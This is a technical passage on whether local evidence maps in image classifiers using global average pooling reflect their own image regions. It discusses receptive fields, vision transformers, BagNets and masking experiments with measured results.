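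As with strides, the class score of a GAP classifier is still the exact average of its local scores, but the same content may count differently in different positions. In the five-pixel example, a single layer is enough to make a bright pixel count in the second position but not in the first, even though the average weights every cell equally.

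## What part of the image a local score depends on

The third premise is that each local score describes the image region at its cell. In ResNet-50 that region is a square of 32×32 pixels, so the premise holds best if a cell's vector depends almost entirely on the pixels in its own square. The architecture limits which pixels can affect a cell, and training determines how strongly each one does so.

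### How wide a receptive field gets

The simple formula for the width of a receptive field, 1 + L(K − 1) for L layers with K-pixel filters, assumes no strides. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, extend it to layers with strides. If layer l has filters of width k_l and a stride of s_l, the receptive field of a cell in the last layer has a width of

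r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · s_(l−1)

The product of the earlier strides is the distance, in pixels of the photograph, between neighbouring positions in the grid that layer l receives.

| Part of ResNet-50 | Filters wider than one position | Pixels per position | Added width |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | one, 7×7 | 1 | 6 |
| Max pooling | one, 3×3 | 2 | 4 |
| Stage 1 | three, 3×3 | 4 | 24 |
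| Stage 2 | four, 3×3 | 8 | 64 |
| Stage 3 | six, 3×3 | 16 | 192 |
| Stage 4 | three, 3×3 | 32 | 192 |

With the starting pixel, this makes 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the 224-pixel photograph. Even the top-left cell, whose field has its centre near the corner of the photograph, reaches 241 pixels to the right and down. All 49 cells can therefore depend on every pixel. (In some versions of ResNet-50, including PyTorch's, the strides are in different layers and the formula gives 427 pixels. Cells along the top and left edges then miss a ten-pixel strip on the opposite side.)

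Older networks had narrower receptive fields, 195 pixels for AlexNet and 212 for VGG-16, compared with 1,027 for ResNet-101 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2. So if "describes the region" means that nothing outside the region can affect the local score, the premise is false for most modern CNNs. A designer can still keep the fields small, as in the BagNet family.

### How much distant pixels matter

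Pixels at the edge of a receptive field usually have much less influence than those at the centre. If three layers over a row of pixels each add up three adjacent values, the output depends on seven pixels, which have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to it. With ten such layers, the field is 21 pixels wide, and the central pixel has 8,953 paths to the output while each outermost pixel has one.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured each pixel's influence on a cell by the gradient of the cell's value with respect to that pixel. They called the pixels with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. For simple linear networks, they proved that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical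 field grows linearly, so the effective field becomes a smaller fraction of the theoretical one as layers are added.

They then measured a ResNet trained to label every part of a street scene. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, close to ResNet-50's. Its effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after. If ResNet-50 behaves similarly, a cell depends mainly on an area nearly five cells across, which is much smaller than the whole photograph but much larger than the square beneath the cell. Because the effective field grew during training, the architecture alone doesn't determine how local a cell is.

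A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the pixels, but larger, carefully chosen changes can have more effect. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this on classifiers that compare each cell's vector with learned prototypes of bird parts. These classifiers show the user a box around the area that best matches a prototype. Sacha and colleagues altered only the pixels outside the box, searching for the change that would most weaken the match.

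In a standard model built on ResNet-34, the match weakened by 23.7% on average, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. With VGG16, which has a narrower receptive field, the match weakened by 7.0%. Receptive fields are only part of the explanation, because the match weakened by just 3.4% in another ResNet-34 model that measures similarity differently. When Sacha and colleagues covered random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise, the standard model's drop in match shrank from 23.7% to 5.0%, and its accuracy on normal images rose slightly. These drops come from a search for the most damaging change, so ordinary differences in the background should matter less.

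### Layers that connect every cell to the whole image

In some networks, a local score can depend on the whole image even when its calculated receptive field is smaller. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) introduced a block that applies global average pooling in the middle of a CNN. A small network turns the channel averages into one factor per channel, between 0 and 1, and the block multiplies each channel by its factor.

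In a simplified version, each channel is multiplied by a factor equal to the sigmoid of its own average. Suppose a channel has the values 2, 0, 0 and 0 in four cells. Its average is 0.5 and its factor is 0.62, so the first cell's value becomes 1.24. If a new object raises the last cell to 6, the average becomes 2 and the factor 0.88. The first cell's value then rises to 1.76, although nothing near it has changed. *Galaxy Morphology Classification using EfficientNet Architectures* (2020) describes the use of these blocks in EfficientNet, a family of CNNs.

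Vision transformers cut the image into patches and keep one vector for each. In a self-attention layer, each patch's vector receives a weighted average of all the patches' vectors, with weights that the layer computes from those vectors. Even in the first layer, the vector for a patch in one corner can therefore take in information from the opposite corner.

In a vision transformer, the patches can be nearly interchangeable by the last layer. Many of these models classify from a class token, an extra vector that collects information from the patches. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports an experiment in which this token was left out until the last layer and images were then classified from single patches. A single patch classified 75.75% of the validation images correctly on average across patch positions, and 80.16% at the best position. If every patch gives the right class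 wherever the object is, a map of local predictions shows little about where the object is.

Global average pooling may encourage the vector at each position to carry information about the whole image. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner et al., 2021) compared transformers trained with a class token to transformers trained with global average pooling, using a separate linear classifier for each patch position. In the last layers of the network with pooling, classifiers trained on a single patch did about as well as one trained on the average of all patches. In the network with a class token, the single-patch classifiers did poorly, probably because each patch's vector still described its own part of the image.

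Raghu and colleagues found mixed evidence for ResNets. The effective receptive fields they measured were highly local and grew gradually from layer to layer. But a cell in the last block resembled image patches from a broad area about as much as it resembled the patch at its own location.

### Gathering all the evidence in the top-left cell

The averaging identity holds for rotated and flat evidence maps, and for a network that collects evidence from the whole grid and puts it in the top-left cell.

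A CNN could do this with a few extra layers, assuming its features are never negative, as after ReLU. A 13×13 filter of ones reaches the whole 7×7 grid from any cell, so it can give every cell a channel's total over the grid. Zero padding allows another channel, "corner", to be 1 in the top-left cell and 0 elsewhere. If M is larger than any possible total, then ReLU(total − M × (1 − corner)) keeps the total in the top-left cell and is zero in all the others. Each channel's average stays the same, so the class scores don't change for any image.

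In this example, a 2×2 grid covers a photograph with a dog in the bottom right quarter and plain wall elsewhere. Before the extra layers, each cell depends only on its own quarter of the photograph. The local "dog" score is 4 for the dog and 0 for wall or black pixels, with no constant added.

| Quarter | Share of the score before gathering | Share after gathering | Drop in the score if someone blacks out the quarter (both networks) |
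|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both networks, the class score is 1 and equals the average of the local scores. But a heatmap of the second network highlights a piece of wall. The two networks compute the same function of the pixels, so no test of the class scores can distinguish them, whatever images or masks it uses.

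A cell's share of the score is therefore a different quantity from the effect of deleting the pixels beneath it. The share is sᵢ/n. If x is the original image and x′ the image after the deletion, the effect of the deletion is

score(x) − score(x′) = [(s₁(x) − s₁(x′)) + … + (sₙ(x) − sₙ(x′))]/n

This sum includes the change in every cell. It is certain to equal cell i's share only if the deletion reduces that cell's local score to zero and leaves the others unchanged. With receptive fields as wide as ResNet-50's, neither condition is guaranteed.

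The standard loss depends only on the class scores, so it has no term that keeps evidence in place, although nothing in ordinary training pushes the network to collect evidence in a corner.

### Transformers with object information in the background

A milder version of this occurs in trained transformers. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) looked for the cell whose vector is most similar to the vector for the whole image. This cell was inside the box around the object in 68.4% of ImageNet images for a ResNet, but in only 42.7% for a vision transformer.

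They then masked pixels in the input image. Masking the half of the patches most similar to the whole-image vector did not reduce the transformer's accuracy and could raise it slightly. Masking the least similar patches reduced accuracy sharply. So the cells most similar to the whole-image vector lay mostly over pixels the transformer did not need for classification, and information about the object must have reached those cells from other parts of the image.

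When Shi and colleagues limited self-attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller transformer, the cell most similar to the whole-image vector was inside the box in 59.8% of images, up from 50.1%. This supports the idea that attention spreads the information. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%, so the spreading also helps the classifier. These results do not directly measure evidence maps, because a cell can be similar to the whole-image vector without having a high local score for the right class.

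Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, traced one route by which information reaches patches in DINOv2. About halfway through the network, some background patches start to take in an unusually large amount of information from the class token. A few layers later, their vectors become extremely long. Blocking the flow from the class token to the patches reduced the average length of these vectors by 76%. A transformer that uses global average pooling and has no class token lacks this route, but its patches can still exchange information directly.

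### Local predictions inside and outside the object's box

Karjauv compared local scores with object positions for five pretrained ImageNet classifiers. EfficientNet-B0, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B are CNNs, Swin-B is a transformer, and MaxViT-B combines convolution with attention. All five end in a 7×7 grid, global average pooling and a linear head.

Karjauv applied each head to all 49 cells and recorded each cell's top class, the class with the highest local score of the 1,000. A cell counted as an object cell if its square overlapped a box around the labelled object, and as a background cell otherwise. Karjauv also ran each network on two altered copies of every image, one with the object covered and one with everything else covered.

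| Network | Correct class for the image | Correct class in object cells | Images with at least one correct object cell | Images with the object's class in a background cell | The same with the object covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 78.4% | 44.0% | 93.7% | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 33.7% | 94.3% | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.7% | 58.3% | 94.7% | 55.2% | 34.7% |
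| Swin-B | 83.1% | 75.2% | 94.2% | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT-B | 84.7% | 77.3% | 94.8% | 90.3% | 37.9% |

The fourth column uses a lenient criterion, because an image passes if just one cell among as many as 49 is correct. In ResNet-50, 94.3% of images pass even though two thirds of the object cells have the wrong top class. The third column is too strict. It counts cells at the corners of a box, which may contain no part of the object, and it marks a cell as wrong if its "hen" score is high but slightly below its "cock" score.

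Karjauv also used a set of corrected ImageNet labels that lists several valid classes for some images. ResNet-50's prediction for the image matched one of these labels in 86.1% of cases, while the top classes of its cells included 92.0% of all the valid labels. This comparison is lenient too, because it does not penalize wrong classes in the cells.

Covering the background hardly changed the accuracy of the object cells. It went from 33.7% to 33.5% in ResNet-50 and from 75.2% to 76.0% in Swin, and the largest change was 1.8 points. This is good evidence for a weak form of the third premise, that the pixels inside the box are enough to produce the local predictions there. It doesn't show that each cell depends on its own square, since a cell over a dog's tail may get its "dog" score from the head.

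Background cells are harder to reconcile with the premise. In Swin, the object's class scored highest in at least one background cell in 89.2% of images, but in only 35.8% once the object was covered. So in most images, the object had been raising its class score in cells outside its box. For ResNet-50, the figure fell only from 34.5% to 28.7%. Karjauv takes this as a sign that evidence spreads further in transformers, while in CNNs it stays closer to local receptive fields.

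The other networks make the contrast less clear. EfficientNet's figure fell by more than half, which might be due to its squeeze-and-excitation blocks, and ConvNeXt's fell by 20.5 points. Karjauv also trained a ResNet-18, a plain CNN without attention or squeeze-and-excitation blocks. Covering the object reduced its figure from 60.8% to 14.9%, a larger proportional drop than Swin's. The small drop for ResNet-50 may therefore have more to do with that particular network than with CNNs in general. This ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 80.3%, about four points above the standard version, so it was presumably trained differently.

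Swin can predict some classes from the surroundings alone. With the ball covered, its top class for a background cell was still "basketball" in 96% of the basketball images, probably because of the players and the court. "Bearskin", a tall military hat, also reached 96%, apparently because of the uniforms.

Karjauv tried to remove background predictions by ignoring cells with low confidence, but many background cells have high confidence. In ConvNeXt, one such rule reduced the share of images with the object's class in the background from 55.2% to 45.4%, but it also reduced the accuracy of the object cells from 58.3% to 54.1%. In Swin, a similar rule reduced the share from 89.2% to 85.7% and the accuracy from 75.2% to 70.7%.

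### The garden spider

In some classes, covering the object made ResNet-50's background cells more likely to have the object's class as their highest-scoring class. The share of images with at least one such cell rose from 33.3% to 71.8% for the jacamar, a tropical bird, and from 33.3% to 66.7% for the garden spider. The increase is surprising, though the exact figures are uncertain because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class.

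Karjauv examined one photograph of a garden spider in its web. In the original, the top class was "garden spider" for the cells over the spider and "spider web" for cells over the web. When the spider was covered, some of the web cells switched to "garden spider". An obvious explanation is that the web itself raises the network's "garden spider" score, and that this effect shows only when the spider is hidden.

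To test this, Karjauv used an image generator to remove the spider and fill in the web. The web cells in this picture still scored highest for "spider web". When Karjauv put the same mask on the spiderless picture, some of the web cells again switched to "garden spider". Changing the mask's colour made no difference. So in this photograph, the mask caused the switch, not the spider's absence. Why the mask favours that class is unknown, and the test covers only one image.

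Cells around a mask can respond to its unnatural edges because their receptive fields extend into it. Karjauv therefore warns that occlusion results need cautious reading. This applies to ResNet-50's small drop from 34.5% to 28.7%, which is a net change. If masks add the object's class to the background in some images, those additions offset part of the decrease in others, and the net drop may understate how much the background cells depend on the object.

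*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) documents the same problem for predictions about whole images. Blacking out pixels pushes a classifier towards unrelated classes and interferes with its use of the remaining pixels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* reproduces an example with a photograph of a flatworm, which looks a little like a crossword when random patches are blacked out. A ResNet-50 predicted classes such as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling" whether the researchers removed the most important patches, the least important ones or random ones.

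A vision transformer kept its original prediction for the flatworm or gave a reasonable alternative. Researchers can also delete patches more cleanly from a transformer's input, by leaving out their vectors without replacing them. A CNN needs some value for every pixel, so the effect of deleting a region always depends partly on what replaces it.

### When the image-level prediction is wrong

ImageNet-A is a collection of natural photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to get wrong. ResNet-50 classifies only 7.2% of them correctly, but in 38.9% at least one of its 49 cells gives the correct class the highest score. The corresponding figures are 3.8% and 30.6% for EfficientNet, 17.9% and 51.9% for ConvNeXt, 18.0% and 51.1% for Swin, and 23.3% and 56.9% for MaxViT.

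Karjauv concludes that the right evidence is often present in the grid and that many of these errors arise when the network averages it with everything else. The gap is large enough to make this plausible. But ImageNet-A has no bounding boxes, so the cell with the correct class on top could be anywhere in the picture, and a network whose 49 cells all have different top classes has 49 chances to be right. A useful control would count how often some cell has a plausible wrong class on top. If that happened nearly as often as some cell had the correct class on top, nobody could use the map to correct the prediction without already knowing the answer.

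Karjauv also followed an adversarial attack, in which small, deliberate pixel changes made a classifier predict "sombrero". Over 20 steps, the attack changed one cell after another to "sombrero" until that class dominated the average. In this example, the map helps show how the error arose, which the class score alone does not.

### Learning locations from image labels

A network can learn where objects are from labels for whole images, even when those labels are incomplete. Karjauv connects this to multiple-instance learning, in which labels apply to sets of items rather than to individual items. Here the image is the set and the cells are its items.

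To test this under controlled conditions, Karjauv generated 500,000 training images, each containing three to five geometric symbols from a set of 20 kinds, and labeled each image with one of its visible symbols, chosen at random. A ResNet-18 and a small transformer, both with global average pooling, learned from these labels alone.

Both networks predicted the label of about 26% of the test images. This is close to the best possible result, because a network that recognizes every symbol still has to guess which one the label names:

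(1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/3 ≈ 0.261

The local predictions were much better. In cells that contained part of a symbol, the top class matched a symbol in that cell 94% of the time for ResNet-18 and 63% of the time for the transformer. The ResNet-18 result is strong evidence that training can align local scores with objects even when the loss uses no location information. However, the test conditions are rare in photographs: the symbols were small (at most 68 pixels before rotation), and their positions and combinations were random, so the surroundings gave no clue to a symbol's class.

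The local accuracy of the transformer's map fell from 63% after 32 passes through the data to 35.5% after 74. Karjauv had not tuned the training for transformers and does not treat the result as a ranking of the two designs. But the drop shows that a loss on the class score does not guarantee that the map stays accurate.

In another experiment, Karjauv took ten pretrained encoders, kept their weights fixed, and trained only a linear head on photographs containing 80 classes of everyday objects. Again, each training image had one label, chosen at random from the objects present. With DINOv2, the correct class scored highest in at least one object cell in 93.5% of the test images. With the original DINO transformer, this happened in only 51.6% of the images, while the object's class scored highest in at least one background cell in 90.5%. Covering the objects reduced the background figure only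 to 84.2%, so most of these background predictions did not depend on the object. Some may reflect an object's typical surroundings, and with only 80 classes, chance matches in a single cell are also more likely.

### Local scores from a nonlinear head

To see how informative local scores are when they no longer average to the class score, Karjauv trained two versions of ResNet-18, one with the usual linear head and one with a head of three layers separated by ReLU.

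| Network | Head | Correct class for the image | Correct class in object cells | Images with at least one correct object cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Linear | 70.5% | 52.8% | 87.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Three layers | 71.4% | 16.3% | 83.4% |
| ViT-S/32 (transformer) | Linear | 70.3% | 49.7% | 89.6% |
| ViT-S/32 (transformer) | Three layers | 70.1% | 47.4% | 89.2% |

The two ResNet-18 classifiers are about equally accurate, but the nonlinear head reduces the accuracy of the object cells from 52.8% to 16.3%. The lenient criterion barely reflects this change, with a drop of only 3.9 points. Karjauv suggests that the nonlinear head relies on combinations of features that exist only after pooling, such as an ear in one cell with a muzzle in another. The head receives only pooled vectors during training, so a single cell's vector may be unlike the inputs it was trained on.

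In the transformer, the nonlinear head makes little difference. Karjauv attributes this to self-attention, which mixes information from the whole image into each patch's vector before pooling. If so, the head still works on single cells because their vectors resemble the pooled vector. The transformer's local predictions are then accurate partly because of this mixing, which also puts the object's class into background cells.

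## BagNets: classifiers whose regions contribute independently

A local score in ResNet-50 can depend on pixels from the whole photograph. BagNets, a family of CNNs from 2019, keep their receptive fields small so that each local score depends on only one small region. They are named after an older kind of classifier, the bag of visual words, in which each local feature adds a fixed amount to the score.

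### Bags of visual words

A bag-of-words model of a text counts how often each word occurs and ignores the order. Before deep learning, many vision researchers treated photographs the same way. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (Lampert, Blaschko and Hofmann, 2008) describes a typical version. At many points in the photograph, a program computes a descriptor, a list of numbers that summarizes the nearby pixels. It replaces each descriptor with the closest of 1,000 visual words, which are typical descriptors that a clustering algorithm picked in advance. The photograph then becomes a histogram h, a list of 1,000 counts, one for each visual word.

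To decide whether the photograph shows a cat, a support-vector machine (a standard classifier of the time) compares h with the histograms hᵢ of its training images:

f(I) = β + Σᵢ αᵢ (h·hᵢ)

Training sets the constant β and the numbers αᵢ. Since the formula is linear in h, all the terms for one visual word k can be collected into a single weight w(k), the sum over training images of αᵢ times the count of word k in image i. If cⱼ is the visual word at point j, the score becomes

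f(I) = β + w(c₁) + w(c₂) + … + w(cₙ)

Suppose the word for "spokes" has a weight of 0.5 in a bicycle classifier. Every occurrence then adds 0.5 to the bicycle score, whatever else is in the photograph, just as a balcony adds 200 euros in the rent model.

Lampert and colleagues used this to find objects. The score of any rectangle, apart from β, is the sum of the weights of the points inside it. Adding the positive weights inside the largest rectangle in a family to the negative weights inside the smallest gives an upper limit on the score of every rectangle in that family. A search can therefore discard most families without examining their members. Their search found the best rectangle in under 40 milliseconds on average, with fewer than 20,000 evaluations of this limit. An exhaustive search would have needed over 10 billion evaluations of the classifier.

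For rigid objects such as cars, they used spatial pyramids, which divide the image into grids of several sizes and keep a separate histogram for each cell. The score is still a sum over local features, but a feature's weight depends on its position, as it does after flattening.

### How a BagNet limits each cell to a patch

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) combined this kind of scoring with features learned by a deep network. They changed a few strides in ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which combine the channels at one position and don't widen the receptive field. They built three versions, BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, named after the width in pixels of the image patch that each cell can depend on.

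The widths follow from the formula for receptive fields. BagNet-33 keeps five layers of 3×3 filters. Neighbouring positions in the inputs to these layers are 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels apart, so the layers add 2, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels to the receptive field, widening it from 1 pixel to 33. Using 1×1 filters in the last of the five layers reduces the width to 17, and using them in the last two reduces it to 9.

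The rest of the network is familiar. It produces a vector of 2,048 numbers for each patch, then applies a linear head, an average and a softmax. Brendel and Bethge explain on their code page that running the network on the whole image is equivalent to splitting the image into patches, so nobody has to cut it up by hand.

Brendel and Bethge contrast this with class activation mapping on an ordinary CNN, whose features come from the whole image.

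Even in a BagNet, a cell's share of the score is not quite the effect of deleting its patch, because the patches overlap. They are only 8 pixels apart, so in BagNet-33, whose patches are 33 pixels wide, most pixels belong to at least 16 patches. Blacking out one patch can change the local scores of up to 81 cells, while all other local scores stay the same.

### When separate changes add up

Let ℓ(x) be a class score for image x, and let δ₁, δ₂ and so on be changes to different parts of the image. For a BagNet with patches q pixels wide,

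ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σᵢ δᵢ) = Σᵢ [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δᵢ)]

as long as the changes lie more than q pixels apart. The left side is the drop in the score when someone makes all the changes at once. The right side adds up the drops from making each change alone.

The proof has two steps. First, the score is the average of the local scores, so its drop is the average of their drops. Second, no patch is wide enough to touch two of the changes, so the drop that one change causes in a local score doesn't depend on whether the others are present.

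The equation can fail if two changes fall within the same patch, which the condition on distance rules out. Suppose a patch shows two eyes and has a local score of 4. Covering either eye alone lowers the score to 1, and covering both lowers it to 0. The separate drops add up to 6, but the joint drop is only 4.

The equation holds for class scores, not for probabilities.

Brendel and Bethge illustrate the consequence with bicycles. An image of five loose wheels and nothing else, they write, would carry more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. Suppose each wheel adds 0.4 to the score, the frame 0.3, the saddle 0.2 and an empty background nothing:

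| Image | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 2 × 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Five loose wheels | 5 × 0.4 | 2.0 |

The result depends on the numbers, since a frame worth 1.5 would put the bicycle ahead. But the architecture can't add a bonus for having the wheels, frame and saddle in the right places, beyond what shows within a single patch. A wheel 80 pixels across doesn't fit into a 33-pixel patch, so BagNet-33 scores pieces of rim and spokes, and scattered pieces could count as much as a whole wheel.

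### Accuracy and speed

In 2019, BagNet-17 ranked the correct class among its top five for 80.5% of ImageNet images, a top-5 accuracy that Brendel and Bethge describe as AlexNet's level. BagNet-33 reached 87.6%. The best earlier bag-of-features models had reached about 75%.

Top-5 accuracy makes the gap between BagNets and standard networks look small. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) lists top-1 accuracies of 41.4%, 55.1% and 61.3% for the three BagNets, from the smallest patches to the largest. A standard ResNet-50 gets about 76%, and newer networks get about 84%. So small patches are enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, but even the most accurate BagNet is about 15 points below ResNet-50 in top-1 accuracy.

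BagNets are also slower than ResNet-50 because they shrink the grid less and so have more positions to compute. They processed about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

Using small patches may reduce accuracy less in other tasks. In *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network can use patches of 112×112-pixel face images to tell if two photographs show the same person. Their RRFNet was competitive with the best methods using 28-pixel patches and surpassed them using 56-pixel patches, which are half the width of the image.

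They describe its similarity score as a sum of local similarities, but the terms are not independent. RRFNet averages the patch vectors of each face and computes the cosine similarity of the two averages:

similarity = (F_A·F_B) / (‖F_A‖ ‖F_B‖)

The numerator splits into one term for every pair of patches from the two faces, or 33 × 33 = 1,089 terms for the smaller patches. But the denominator contains the lengths of the averaged vectors, so a change to the chin can alter the amount that the eyes contribute. Ozturk and colleagues also trained a separate network for each patch position and added up the patch similarities with fixed weights. That version is exactly additive over pairs of corresponding patches. It did better than a whole-face network on frontal photographs but worse where the pose varied.

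### Tench, typewriters and closed contours

Because each local score comes from a known patch, Brendel and Bethge could search the ImageNet validation images for the highest-scoring patches for a class. For the tench, a large freshwater fish, these often showed fingers in front of a greenish background. Many tench photographs show an angler holding up the catch, so fingers are good evidence for the class.

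The same search explained several errors. BagNets recognize book jackets mainly by their text, so they also find evidence for "book jacket" in T-shirts and websites. They treat typewriter keys as evidence for a handheld computer. In one photograph, which VGG-16 also misclassified, BagNet-33 mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple. The patches with the most evidence for the apple showed the rounded green edges of sliced cucumber.

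BagNet-33 can classify almost as well by counting, for each class, the patches that score above a threshold. Brendel and Bethge replaced every local score with 1 if it was above the threshold and 0 if it was below. With a well-chosen threshold, top-5 accuracy stayed within three to four points of the original. Counting patches this way makes BagNet-33 even more similar to the old histograms of visual words.

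BagNets can also reveal a shortcut in a test. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* examines the task of deciding whether an image contains a closed contour, which seems to require following a line around the whole image. BagNet-33 reached close to 90% accuracy, although none of its patches could contain the whole contour. Its heatmaps showed that it often detected an open contour from the endpoint of a short edge. This clue was reliable because the distracting lines in the training images all had edges longer than 33 pixels. A heatmap from an ordinary ResNet could not have located the clue with the same certainty.

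### Do ordinary networks add up their regions?

Brendel and Bethge suspected that ordinary CNNs work in much the same way, and used the additivity equation to test this. They divided each image into squares and masked every second square in every second row, about a quarter of the image, by replacing each with its average colour. They masked these squares both all together and one at a time. For each network and square size, they then computed the correlation across images between the drop in the class score when all the squares were masked together and the sum of the drops when each was masked alone.

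For VGG-16, the effect of masking the squares together agreed closely with the sum of their separate effects when the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, because its receptive fields are much wider and it has nonlinear layers after its flattened grid, so the near-additivity must come from training. One plausible reason is that pixels far from the center of a receptive field have little influence, as Luo and colleagues found for other CNNs. The hidden layers after the grid would also have to respond almost linearly to these masks.

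Deeper and more accurate networks, such as ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, showed stronger interactions between distant squares than VGG-16 did. Yet these networks end in global average pooling and a single linear layer, so their class scores are exact averages over cells, unlike VGG-16's. This final structure is therefore a poor guide to whether regions of the photograph contribute independently.

The correlation is also a weaker test than the equation. It measures whether the two quantities rise and fall together, and they can do so perfectly without ever being equal. Take the squared average from the earlier comparison of network endings, ((a + b)/2)², and remove a and b from images in which both have the same value:

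| Value of a and b | Joint drop | Sum of separate drops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 13.5 |

The correlation is exactly 1, but the separate drops sum to 50% more than the joint drop in every image. The correlation can therefore be high despite strong interactions, if they follow a similar pattern across images. A low correlation is more informative because it shows that the network is not additive for these masks. Mask edges may also cause some of the interactions.

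### Jang's doubts and the authors' reply

The AI researcher Eric Jang (2019) welcomed the BagNet paper in a blog post but was "a bit skeptical" of the methods behind the claim that VGG resembles a BagNet. He didn't say which step he doubted. The use of a correlation is one reason for caution, and Brendel and Bethge's second experiment, which scrambled the images, gives another.

For that experiment they used a texture-synthesis algorithm, which makes a new image with the same feature statistics as the original but a different arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy was 90.1% on the originals and 79.4% on the scrambled versions, in many of which people find the object hard to recognize. However, the algorithm matches statistics of the hidden layers of a VGG-type network, so the scrambled images preserve the features that VGG-16 is likely to use, which gives it an advantage over people. Brendel and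 Bethge note that the algorithm does not work with the features of ResNets or DenseNets, so there is no equivalent test for those networks.

A network can ignore how image regions are arranged and still combine them non-additively, so even perfect accuracy on scrambled images would not show that each region adds its own amount to the class score.

According to Jang, the authors attribute the difference between BagNets and networks such as ResNets and DenseNets to either "a more non-linear classifier on top of the local features" or larger local features. ResNets and DenseNets have a linear head, so the nonlinear classifier would have to be their late convolutional layers. But those layers also widen the area each cell depends on, so the two explanations are hard to separate. *Shape or Texture* (2021) offers some support for the general idea. It found that deeper networks have more neurons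 that encode shape and fewer that encode texture, and recognizing a shape often means combining parts that are far apart.

Changing a few pixels, or even one, can alter a CNN's whole prediction. Jang also took such adversarial examples as proof that CNNs combine information globally, but an additive classifier can fail in the same way. BagNet-33 averages scores over a 24×24 grid of 576 cells. If "dog" leads "cat" by 0.1 on average, and changing one pixel lowers that lead by 4 in each of 16 cells, the average lead falls by 64/576 = 0.11 and "cat" wins. To show that regions interact, one has to compare the effect of changing them together with the effects of changing them separately, as Brendel and Bethge did.

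### Masking guided by BagNet maps

In another test, Brendel and Bethge used BagNet heatmaps to decide which parts of an image to hide from a different network. They masked the 100 squares of 8×8 pixels with the highest values, about 13% of the image, and measured the average probability remaining for the leading class. A lower probability means that the masked squares were more important to the network's prediction. They compared the BagNet heatmaps with four methods that compute a map from the tested network itself. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference image, did best of the four.

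| Tested network | DeepLIFT | BagNet-9 | BagNet-17 | BagNet-33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.151 | 0.193 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.379 | 0.281 | 0.263 | 0.291 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.479 | 0.394 | 0.371 | 0.393 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.423 | 0.339 | 0.326 | 0.359 |

BagNet-17's maps did best for all four networks, although they came from a different model. This is good evidence that the networks rely on many of the same small image parts. We can infer little from it about how the networks combine those parts, since masking the eyes would also lower the confidence of a network that multiplied the evidence from two eyes. VGG-16 lost the most confidence and the deeper networks lost less, which fits the other results.

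### Later tests of arrangement and interaction

Other researchers had reached similar conclusions about local features. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, networks classified silhouettes nearly as well when the parts were rearranged, but did very badly when the overall shape stayed the same and the outline was made jagged.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its original accuracy with a 3×3 grid. With a 6×6 grid, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. They conclude that this network depends heavily on local shape. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% rather than 28%, so the dependence is partly due to training.

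The drop to 28% doesn't show that ResNet-50 combines distant regions. The pieces in the 6×6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel patch lies entirely inside one piece at only about one in 50 possible positions. The shuffle would therefore also alter nearly all of BagNet-33's patches.

Doshi and colleagues designed a test that is very hard to solve using only local features. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A classifier that scored each piece separately and added up the results would give both pictures the same scores. A network passes only if it classifies both pictures correctly out of nine categories, which happens by chance in about 1% of pairs.

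| Network | Pairs with both objects correct |
|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 2.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 1.4% |
| BagNet-33 | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on class labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images with text | 77.8% |

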